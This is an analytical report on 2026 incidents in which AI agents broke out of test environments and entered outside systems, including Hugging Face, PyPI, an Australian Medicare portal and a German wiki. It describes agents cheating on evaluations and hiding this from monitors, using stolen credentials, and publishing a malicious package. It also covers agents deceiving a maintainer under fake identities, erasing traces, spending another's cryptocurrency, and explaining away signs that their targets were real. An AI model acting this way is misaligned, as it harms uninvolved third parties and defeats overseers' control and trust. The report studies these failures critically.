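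METR believes that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of these milestones, even if it ran for a very long time. But those milestones mostly concern cheating on the test. METR also cautions that the agents did not find a general way past the scorer during the period it studied, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

Nobody has tested whether a single agent could have carried out the intrusion. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to one instance of the research model, which suggests that a few agents did much of the decisive work. The others made the attack faster and broader, and probably harder for defenders to stop by disabling any one agent.

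### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating on a test by looking for its solutions. Hugging Face likewise concluded that the agent meant to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

METR gives a more complicated account. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face was hosting records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them how the scorer worked. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there were no proper solutions to steal.

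The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how to fool a scoring check that OpenAI had never switched on. According to METR, they could have gotten perfect scores just by submitting the flags they had calculated.

METR's account of the motive is probably better, because METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. Both motives may have been present, since agents asked on the board for material about their tasks and downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file. Dubach makes the fair point in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that neither account proves a human-like motive or general hostility.

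The distinction matters for judging how much worse the attack could have become, because an agent that wants an answer file can stop once it has found one, while an agent looking for clues about an imaginary scorer has no obvious place to stop. The board's main organiser sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's infrastructure and the machines that supplied ExploitGym's target programs, so that they could replace those programs with easier ones. They found no connection.

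Tampering would have served that plan, so the agents' narrow aim is less reassuring than it looks if all they wanted was to copy answers. An agent did something similar inside OpenAI when it got the package server to store the agent's own package under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run the substitute.

METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and joined in anyway.

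### What the agents took and what they did not reach

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, left open whether the attack had affected customers' data. In its timeline of 27 July, the company concluded that the agents had accessed the content of five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents had also read operational records of search queries, but no other customer information. An earlier version of the timeline, which Axios quoted, described the five datasets as challenge solutions, but Hugging Face softened this wording on 30 July.

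That figure may be slightly too low. OpenAI's report mentions an agent that read ten protected rows from a model evaluation dataset hosted on Hugging Face, but it doesn't specify whether this was one of the five datasets.

The figure of five datasets measures the customer content involved, as Dubach points out, and is a poor guide to how far the agents got. They downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its private network, several cloud services and its internal messaging platform, and read one protected object that contained 136 keys. One agent made some of the stolen data public by copying a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Others stored encrypted files in public places on the site.

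The agents also misused accounts belonging to several outside parties. Besides the Modal customer's account, they used one on a file storage service, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, to store stolen credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no effect on Organization 1 beyond that one user's account. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had accessed four public services in addition to Hugging Face.

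Hugging Face also had to pay for the cleanup. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and advised its users to replace their own access tokens. It apologised for any disruption but did not report an outage.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or applications, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. It also found no bulk extraction from the internal database that the agents had reached, and no changes to that database on the servers it examined. OpenAI first said that the models had breached Hugging Face's production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports that the timeline corrected this, showing that network restrictions stopped the agents when they tried to reach the site's main database. Hugging Face's controls also blocked 84 attempts to access its stores of credentials and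 cluster keys.

Some of this was due to the agents' restraint or lack of interest, and some to defence. The refused attempts and the blocked database are clear cases of defence. The source code is harder to judge. An agent changed a private repository and got its code to run in an automated check, but the change was not put into Hugging Face's software, which would have been the last step.

No authority appears to have rated the incident on a scale like the British one. Category 3 requires a serious impact on a large organisation, and the actual harm seems to have been smaller than that. Any argument for a higher rating would have to be based on what the agents could have done next with their access.

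### How Hugging Face caught the attack and OpenAI found its source

Hugging Face has an automated system that uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise. Several signals taken together revealed the intrusion. The agents had moved through the clusters over a weekend. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the alerts were slower during the intrusion.

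The investigators then had to analyze thousands of commands. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because a defender's logs full of attack commands look much like an attacker's work. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, which they ran on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI's agents had been running without the company's usual cyber filters, which are of the same general kind as those that delayed Hugging Face's response.

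When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model the system used. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an unrestricted open one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the intrusion while investigating a separate problem. On 19 July, an alert led it to agents that were breaking into its own infrastructure during an ExploitGym run. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, called this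 the best detail of the story. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The attribution is strong because two companies working separately arrived at the same credentials and the same account. But it came a week after the attack ended and depended partly on the agents leaving stolen credentials where OpenAI could find them. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI from the server name.

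A similar delay could be dangerous in a more serious incident. Schneier, a security expert, suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. He also asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A commenter on his post replied that the law depends on intent, which would be hard to prove because the incident looked more like recklessness.

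### How far to trust the accounts

OpenAI has reasons to understate the harm and to exaggerate its models' abilities. Its report says the incident showed that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", which seems generous to them. The agents found zero-days, which is impressive, but they also relied on credentials that people had left in public, an application with no login and servers that trusted uploaded files. Several of Hugging Face's strict controls held.

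Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, provided the main check on OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one covering nearly every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators traced 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that the agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to have withheld transcripts from a large group of agents, although it also supplied the copy of the message board.

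OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to redact anything not already public. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and they did not assess how badly the agents had compromised Hugging Face, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation.

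METR's own report contains grounds for doubting the investigators' independence. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. It also depends on good relations with AI companies, and it admits that concern about discouraging them from allowing future investigations affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. METR stands by its findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI. That is some evidence that the pressure did not change much of substance, though it could still have affected the tone or which questions the investigators pursued.

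The reliance on AI analysis is arguably a bigger problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which may have made the conduct look more innocent or the coordination more impressive. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators. Some of the agents under investigation had also tampered with parts of their own transcripts, though every successful case METR found was a small and obvious test.

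These weaknesses matter less for the number of agents on the board and the volume of messages, which come from fairly simple searches of the records and are probably about right. The claims about motive, leadership and what the agents achieved together depend much more on a model's summaries. It is reasonable to accept that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, but to be less sure who led it or how much the cooperation helped.

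Hugging Face is the best source on the damage because it had logs from both its own platform and the launchpad. But it also had a strong incentive to reassure its customers, and its finding of "no evidence of tampering" can cover only the systems and records it could check.

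## Other cases in which models entered outside systems

The Hugging Face incident was one of several in 2026 in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered outside systems without authorisation. None of the other cases seems to have been as large. OpenAI said it had found no other activity by its agents that matched Hugging Face in severity or scale, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, and each of Anthropic's cases involved models working alone.

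The number of cases is a little misleading, because at least six of them happened in tests that the same contractor had helped set up. A few of OpenAI's cases are more revealing, because the agents were doing ordinary research and nobody had told them to hack anything.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

Anthropic began searching for other cases in which models had entered outside systems on 23 July, after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion. It identified three the next day and reported them on 30 July. A fourth turned up in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

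All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left some of the machines online, and neither company noticed. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models therefore didn't need a zero-day to get out. They ran without production safeguards but still had their normal safety training.

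### A malicious package on the public Python registry

The case Anthropic found most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5, which had been given the task of breaking into a fictional company. Early in the run, it found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document telling the company's employees to install a particular Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

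Anthropic isn't sure whether this was the intended solution but finds it plausible. It would have been legitimate in a sealed simulation, but on the real internet it was a supply-chain attack on anyone who installed the package.

At its 81st action, the model ran into PyPI's bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and not okay, but then concluded, on poor grounds, that the internet was probably simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

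Opening a PyPI account took the model roughly 1,300 more actions. It needed an email address, which required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency to buy one. When this failed, it found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic said that a human participant who had to do all this would probably have realised that it was no longer just an exercise.

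The model published three versions of the package. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials to the model, which used them to get into the vendor's live database. The model had not identified this company before publishing the package.

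Mythos 5 continued until its session timed out after almost 1,900 actions. At that point it was preparing another malicious package. Anthropic has published the transcript.

The damage was smaller than the figure of 15 systems suggests. Fourteen of the scanners apparently ran the suspicious code safely, as intended. The confirmed harm was the theft of one company's credentials and unauthorised access to its database. However, the damage was limited largely by luck. Hardly anyone had a reason to install a package with that name, so it mostly reached machines that install every package. The one serious victim was a security company, which should have been better prepared for malicious code than almost anyone else.

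### The other three Claude cases

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. A real company had a nearly identical name, and its live application was on the public internet. The model broke in and downloaded the email addresses of all the users. It also read other user data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. It stopped only when the real company's server stopped responding.

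Four separate runs made the same mistake about the same company. The model also found accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. In July, Anthropic said several hundred rows of production data had been exposed and called this the most serious impact of the three cases it knew about at the time.

Opus 4.7 did not think it was in a simulation, and it wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real. But it assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the site was reachable, and it almost never questioned this assumption. Its mistake was about what it had permission to do, so reminding it that the company was real would probably not have helped. Anthropic's later experiments support this.

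The third case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Partway through the run, the machine that the model was supposed to attack shut down automatically because it was set to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for its missing target and ended up on the public internet. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real and decided that it was a sealed replica. It then scanned the surrounding network and concluded that the machines there were targets for other contestants.

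They were in fact unrelated systems. The model tried to enter several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely. Anthropic first reported that the model had entered several, then corrected this on 10 September. Near the end of the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, labelled the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better to such signs, because the newest of the three models was the only one to stop. One model stopping once was weak evidence for that, and the evidence became weaker when the same model kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

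The fourth and oldest case dates from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was already using. The model realised that the task had become impossible and tried to end it. The command for doing so didn't work because of a configuration mistake, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

The model then explored further and reached a third party's machine. A file there contained a password that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials and changed the system's settings to make access easier. It also read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model ran out of tokens. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the others, mainly because the model had tried to quit. That seems fair, although the attempt to quit would not have helped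 the victim.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the organisations affected by the first three cases on 27 July. It initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Anthropic's change of mind about the cause

Anthropic described its cases differently each time it wrote about them. In July, it called the first three closer to "a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test) than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had received false information about their environment, so it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

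On 31 August, Anthropic took a position between the two explanations. It still saw a failure of operational security, but it also identified two alignment problems. The models might have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

By 9 September, Anthropic was plainly calling the behaviour misaligned. It used the terms "biased reasoning", for a model reading evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and "recklessness", for a model that keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

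The main reason for the change was that the July account had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away a lot of evidence that it was not. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

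The later judgement deserves more weight, partly because Anthropic had done more work by then and partly because it is less flattering to the company. But the operational explanation is also true, and Anthropic continues to believe that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. The charge of misalignment is strongest for Mythos 5, whose reasoning identified the problem and then dismissed it, and weakest for the early Opus 4.6, which did its best to stop.

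METR has agreed to investigate all four cases independently. Its agreement with Anthropic lasts eight weeks and can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR. These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI. An outside check is useful because Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the evidence, and its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

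### Other cases involving Irregular

Irregular's tests also led to intrusions by other developers' models. Meta confirmed that one of its models had got into another company's systems, and blamed Irregular for wrongly giving the model internet access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had mistakenly been given internet access during a test with Irregular and had broken into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise.

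It isn't entirely clear whose mistake this was. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the tests included internet access to make them realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular says it has resolved the issues and is developing standards for testing models safely.

These six cases are better evidence about the models than about containment. Three developers trained the models separately, and models from all three attacked uninvolved third parties when someone accidentally left outside access open. The cases probably stem from one misunderstanding with several customers, so they should not count as six separate containment failures.

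The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Google confirmed that this had happened during testing.

### Tests with the internet deliberately switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one in late July. They ran seven models 122 times in total, with the developers' filters off. Nobody told the agents to keep away from real people.

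In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute did 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the number of runs doesn't explain the difference. But one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort, so the total is a poor measure of how often the model behaves like this.

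That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run something harmful. In another instance, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind.

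These were mostly attempts rather than intrusions. The most serious ones failed, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. One member of the public did open the malicious code, but suspected what it was and used an isolated environment. The agent's conduct in the institute's case was still worse in one respect than anything in Anthropic's own four cases. It deceived people and removed traces of its activity, whereas Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its four cases.

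The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. It stopped all the runs within about an hour and published an account on 4 August. This was very quick compared with the other cases. However, AISI concedes that in several instances only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

In August, the American research firm Frontier Security announced that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had got out of one of the institute's sandboxes. Frontier ran the test independently, using the institute's free software, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The institute called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that users have to configure the software themselves, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. Frontier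 said that it hadn't intentionally enabled internet access.

Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reported that Kimi K3 got onto the internet and found the solution to its task on GitHub. This was fairly mild cheating, and the model did not break into anything. The case matters mainly because anyone can download Kimi K3 and run it without the developer watching.

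### The Australian Medicare portal

In nearly all the cases so far, someone had told the model to hack something, so these cases may reveal little about ordinary work. The Medicare case is harder to dismiss because the OpenAI agent's task was to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

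The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password.

OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or given itself lasting access. The government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in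 June* (2026) reports that the model reached four Australian government systems in June.

The known harm was therefore small, but the agent could run commands on a government server. It made very little use of this ability, probably because it was only looking for some figures.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the intrusion caused more anger than the intrusion itself. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past activity after the Hugging Face intrusion. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. That was 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

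The agency's staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived, so not all of the delay was OpenAI's fault. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

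### The German wiki and other websites

OpenAI's agents also misused websites without breaking into them. The best-known example is DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In mid-May, AI agents began using it as a message board.

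The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, reconstructed what had happened from the wiki's edit history. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents spent about two months on the site and made more than 15,000 edits. They exchanged tips on cheating in the tasks OpenAI was using to assess them and on hiding the cheating from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page.

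The evidence linking the activity to OpenAI was circumstantial at first but fairly strong. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site. The company acknowledged the incident after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

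OpenAI said it had not announced the incident because it was similar to others it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is not a good reason, because outsiders need to know about repeat incidents to judge how often agents misbehave, and omitting them makes each published case look more unusual than it was.

Researchers soon found traces of the agents on other websites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made almost 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki and traded more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested a single page on Vanderbilt University's website tens of thousands of times, and these requests recorded their messages in a publicly readable log.

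Most of this was closer to spam than to hacking. The agents had permission to use the web, and the researchers believe that these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the clearest overreach, the agents searched the web for access keys that other people had carelessly left in public, then used them to get data from a site where the FBI publishes crime statistics. The statistics were already public, and the researchers stress that the agents got around restrictions on bots and did not hack a private database. Still, OpenAI's other agents also got into Hugging Face by using keys that weren't theirs.

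### OpenAI's 19 published cases

After the wiki affair, OpenAI set up a voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment. By 16 October, it had described 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most occurred in May or June, but they range from January to 6 October.

Some of the 19 cases were not break-ins. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six, several of which never left OpenAI's own systems. In one, a model in training wrote notes telling itself not to be subservient to people. In another, a model invented a source for an answer. The latest case is also of this kind. A model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

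Some of the other cases involved outside systems. A model looking for earnings figures in a California county used exposed credentials without authorisation, failed to find the figures and made them up. On 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family came across someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test and spent money from it to complete its task. Its reasoning addressed whether this was allowed and concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

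OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added in October as critical. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. The site initially blocked the request, but the model got around the block after repeatedly questioning whether doing so was ethical. In the other, a model looking up public data got into an organisation's systems and changed them.

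OpenAI wrote these brief summaries about its own models and can leave out whatever it likes. Still, they suggest that the Medicare intrusion was part of a pattern in which an agent that can't get the data it needs by permitted means takes whatever other route it finds.

### Testing, training or ordinary use

None of these cases clearly arose while a customer was using a released product. Anthropic's four cases, the institute's, those at Meta and Google, and the cryptocurrency payment all happened in tests. The agents on the German wiki were working on evaluation tasks. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of evaluation and training runs, so it happened during one or the other.

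This is somewhat reassuring, but the companies mostly found cases in tests and training because that is mostly where they looked. Anthropic's wider search focused on evaluations, training environments and the work of its own security researchers. AISI says only that there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

Tests and ordinary use are also not sharply distinct. A customer might ask an agent to look up what a country spends on health care. The main differences in the Medicare case were that the agent was internal and ran without the usual production safeguards.

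Most of these cases would fall in the lowest two categories of the British scale. The Medicare intrusion probably would too, although it could arguably rank higher because it affected a national government. The third category requires at least a considerable risk to central government, and an agent that reads the settings of a statistics website probably doesn't pose one.

The victims discovered very little of this themselves. The wiki's moderators noticed strange pages, and an open-source maintainer rejected strange code, but otherwise the news came from the companies that ran the agents or from outside researchers, often months later. The best-documented cases compare as follows:

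| Case | Setting | Duration | Harm | Who discovered it | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 on PyPI | Hacking test, online by mistake | Package available for under an hour | 15 systems ran it; one company's database entered | Anthropic | Under 4 months |
| Opus 4.7 | Hacking test, online by mistake | Four runs of 10 to 34 hours | User data copied, an account deleted | Anthropic | Under 4 months |
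| Internal research model | Hacking test, online by mistake | One run of 10 to 34 hours | One system entered, files copied | Anthropic | Under 4 months |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Hacking test, online by mistake | One run of 10 to 34 hours | Credentials taken, one person's information read | Anthropic | About 8 months |
| AISI's cyber range | Hacking test, online on purpose | 3 days | None found | AISI | 1 week |
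| Medicare portal | Research task in testing or training | One morning | Non-public files read | OpenAI | 83 days (to the government) |
| German wiki | Evaluation tasks with web access | About 2 months | Over 15,000 unwanted edits | Outside researchers | About 3½ months |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Test | One payment | Someone else's money spent | OpenAI | About 3½ months |

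## Why models go beyond what they were authorised to do

The 2026 incidents leave little doubt that frontier models sometimes exceed their scope. The reason is harder to establish, and it affects how widely the second premise applies. An agent that processes invoices is probably safe if the models overstepped only because someone had told them to hack something. But if training has taught models to get around obstacles to finishing a task, the invoice agent might also exceed its scope when it gets stuck.

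### How training can reward overreach

Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The grader often checks only the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. A model that cheats without getting caught therefore earns the same reward as one that does the work, and training reinforces the cheating.

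OpenAI reviewed the training of the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion and found examples of them going beyond what they were authorised to do. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether the outputs matched. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment holding the hidden copy, used this to reach the original, and earned a reward by pasting it into its answer.

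In the other example, the task itself was faulty. An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with an "updated" time of exactly noon on 22 April 2025, but the interface had no way of setting the time. This was routine office work, and nobody had mentioned hacking. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time directly. This earned a reward too.

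OpenAI then searched the recorded reasoning for similar behaviour. Agents probed infrastructure outside their task increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Cheating also increased, although most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. Both increases would be expected if rewards were the cause, but a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model will find more openings even if its tendencies stay the same.

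The research model also had some earlier practice with the channel it later misused. According to OpenAI, it was in training while agents could reach the internet and leave each other messages through the internal package server. That activity started in May with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive but had no internet access, so it tried to reach the internet through the package server.

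An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence of cause. The company trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then put it and eight ordinary Claude models through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The task had no honest solution, and Anthropic stated in the prompt that exploiting an unrelated flaw would not count. It made the attack steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while the ordinary models, including the normal Opus 4.8, never did.

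Rewards don't fully explain this behaviour. Anthropic searched its training records for cases in which a model noticed a rule and justified breaking it. These made up roughly 2 to 4% of episodes, and the rate stayed flat or fell as training went on. The company could not find a single root cause for the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious Python package. Developers also can't simply punish every shortcut, because, as OpenAI points out, users often want the model to find one.

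### Impossible tasks and persistence

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's agents were taking in July, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's testing. Those 198 are 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this gap arises because an agent that solves its task can submit the answer without asking for help.

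METR reports that ExploitGym's creators consider 30 to 40% of the target programs impossible to exploit through the assigned flaw. If so, models that kept to that flaw should have failed at least 30% of the tasks, but the failure rate was 22%. Either the estimate is too high, or models got some of the answers marked correct by a route the task did not allow.

OpenAI also gave the agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board. This makes sense because an agent with an impossible task runs out of legitimate ideas fairly quickly, and if it keeps working, it has to try something else. The research model's trained persistence would have made this worse, although customers value persistence when a task is long but possible.

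Models were exceeding their authorisation before the 2026 incidents. *When Agents Prefer Hacking To Failure* describes an experiment in which four models, including Claude Opus 4, had to write code for a simple sorting task under varying threats and prohibitions. When the task was impossible, the agents often hacked the tests that checked their code, even if the prompt forbade it, and often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found milder cases on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, where weaker models seeking a workaround could do little more than look up the answer. It identified three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found a solution online and one in which o3, an older model, did.

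One of Anthropic's experiments suggests a simple remedy. The company went back to the internal research model whose target had shut down partway through its exercise, and added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The instruction was less effective once the model had put effort into an alternative. At a later point, when it was already reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

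### Re-running the incidents with different evidence

Anthropic attributes its models' intrusions to biased reasoning (reading evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (pressing on despite possible harm). Both are hard to establish from a transcript alone, because a model that writes "this is a simulation" might be mistaken or making excuses. Anthropic therefore ran experiments to separate what the models could recognise from what they wrote.

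In the simplest experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly concluded this at only three points, about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

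The comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. Anthropic had told the original model that it had no internet access, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation, and the fresh copies lacked that information. The copies were also answering a direct question, while any comments from the original were unprompted. Still, a gap of 78 points is hard to explain by those differences alone.

The other main technique was to cut a transcript off at a chosen action, edit what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If the model behaved differently after the edit, the edited information had probably been affecting its decision.

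| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the systems were real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | Stopped trying to upload the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before the action | Stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
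| Internal research model | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Kept accessing the real company's site in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Kept accessing it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | Kept accessing it in 23%, mostly just reading |
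| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator forbidding access | Stopped in 100% |

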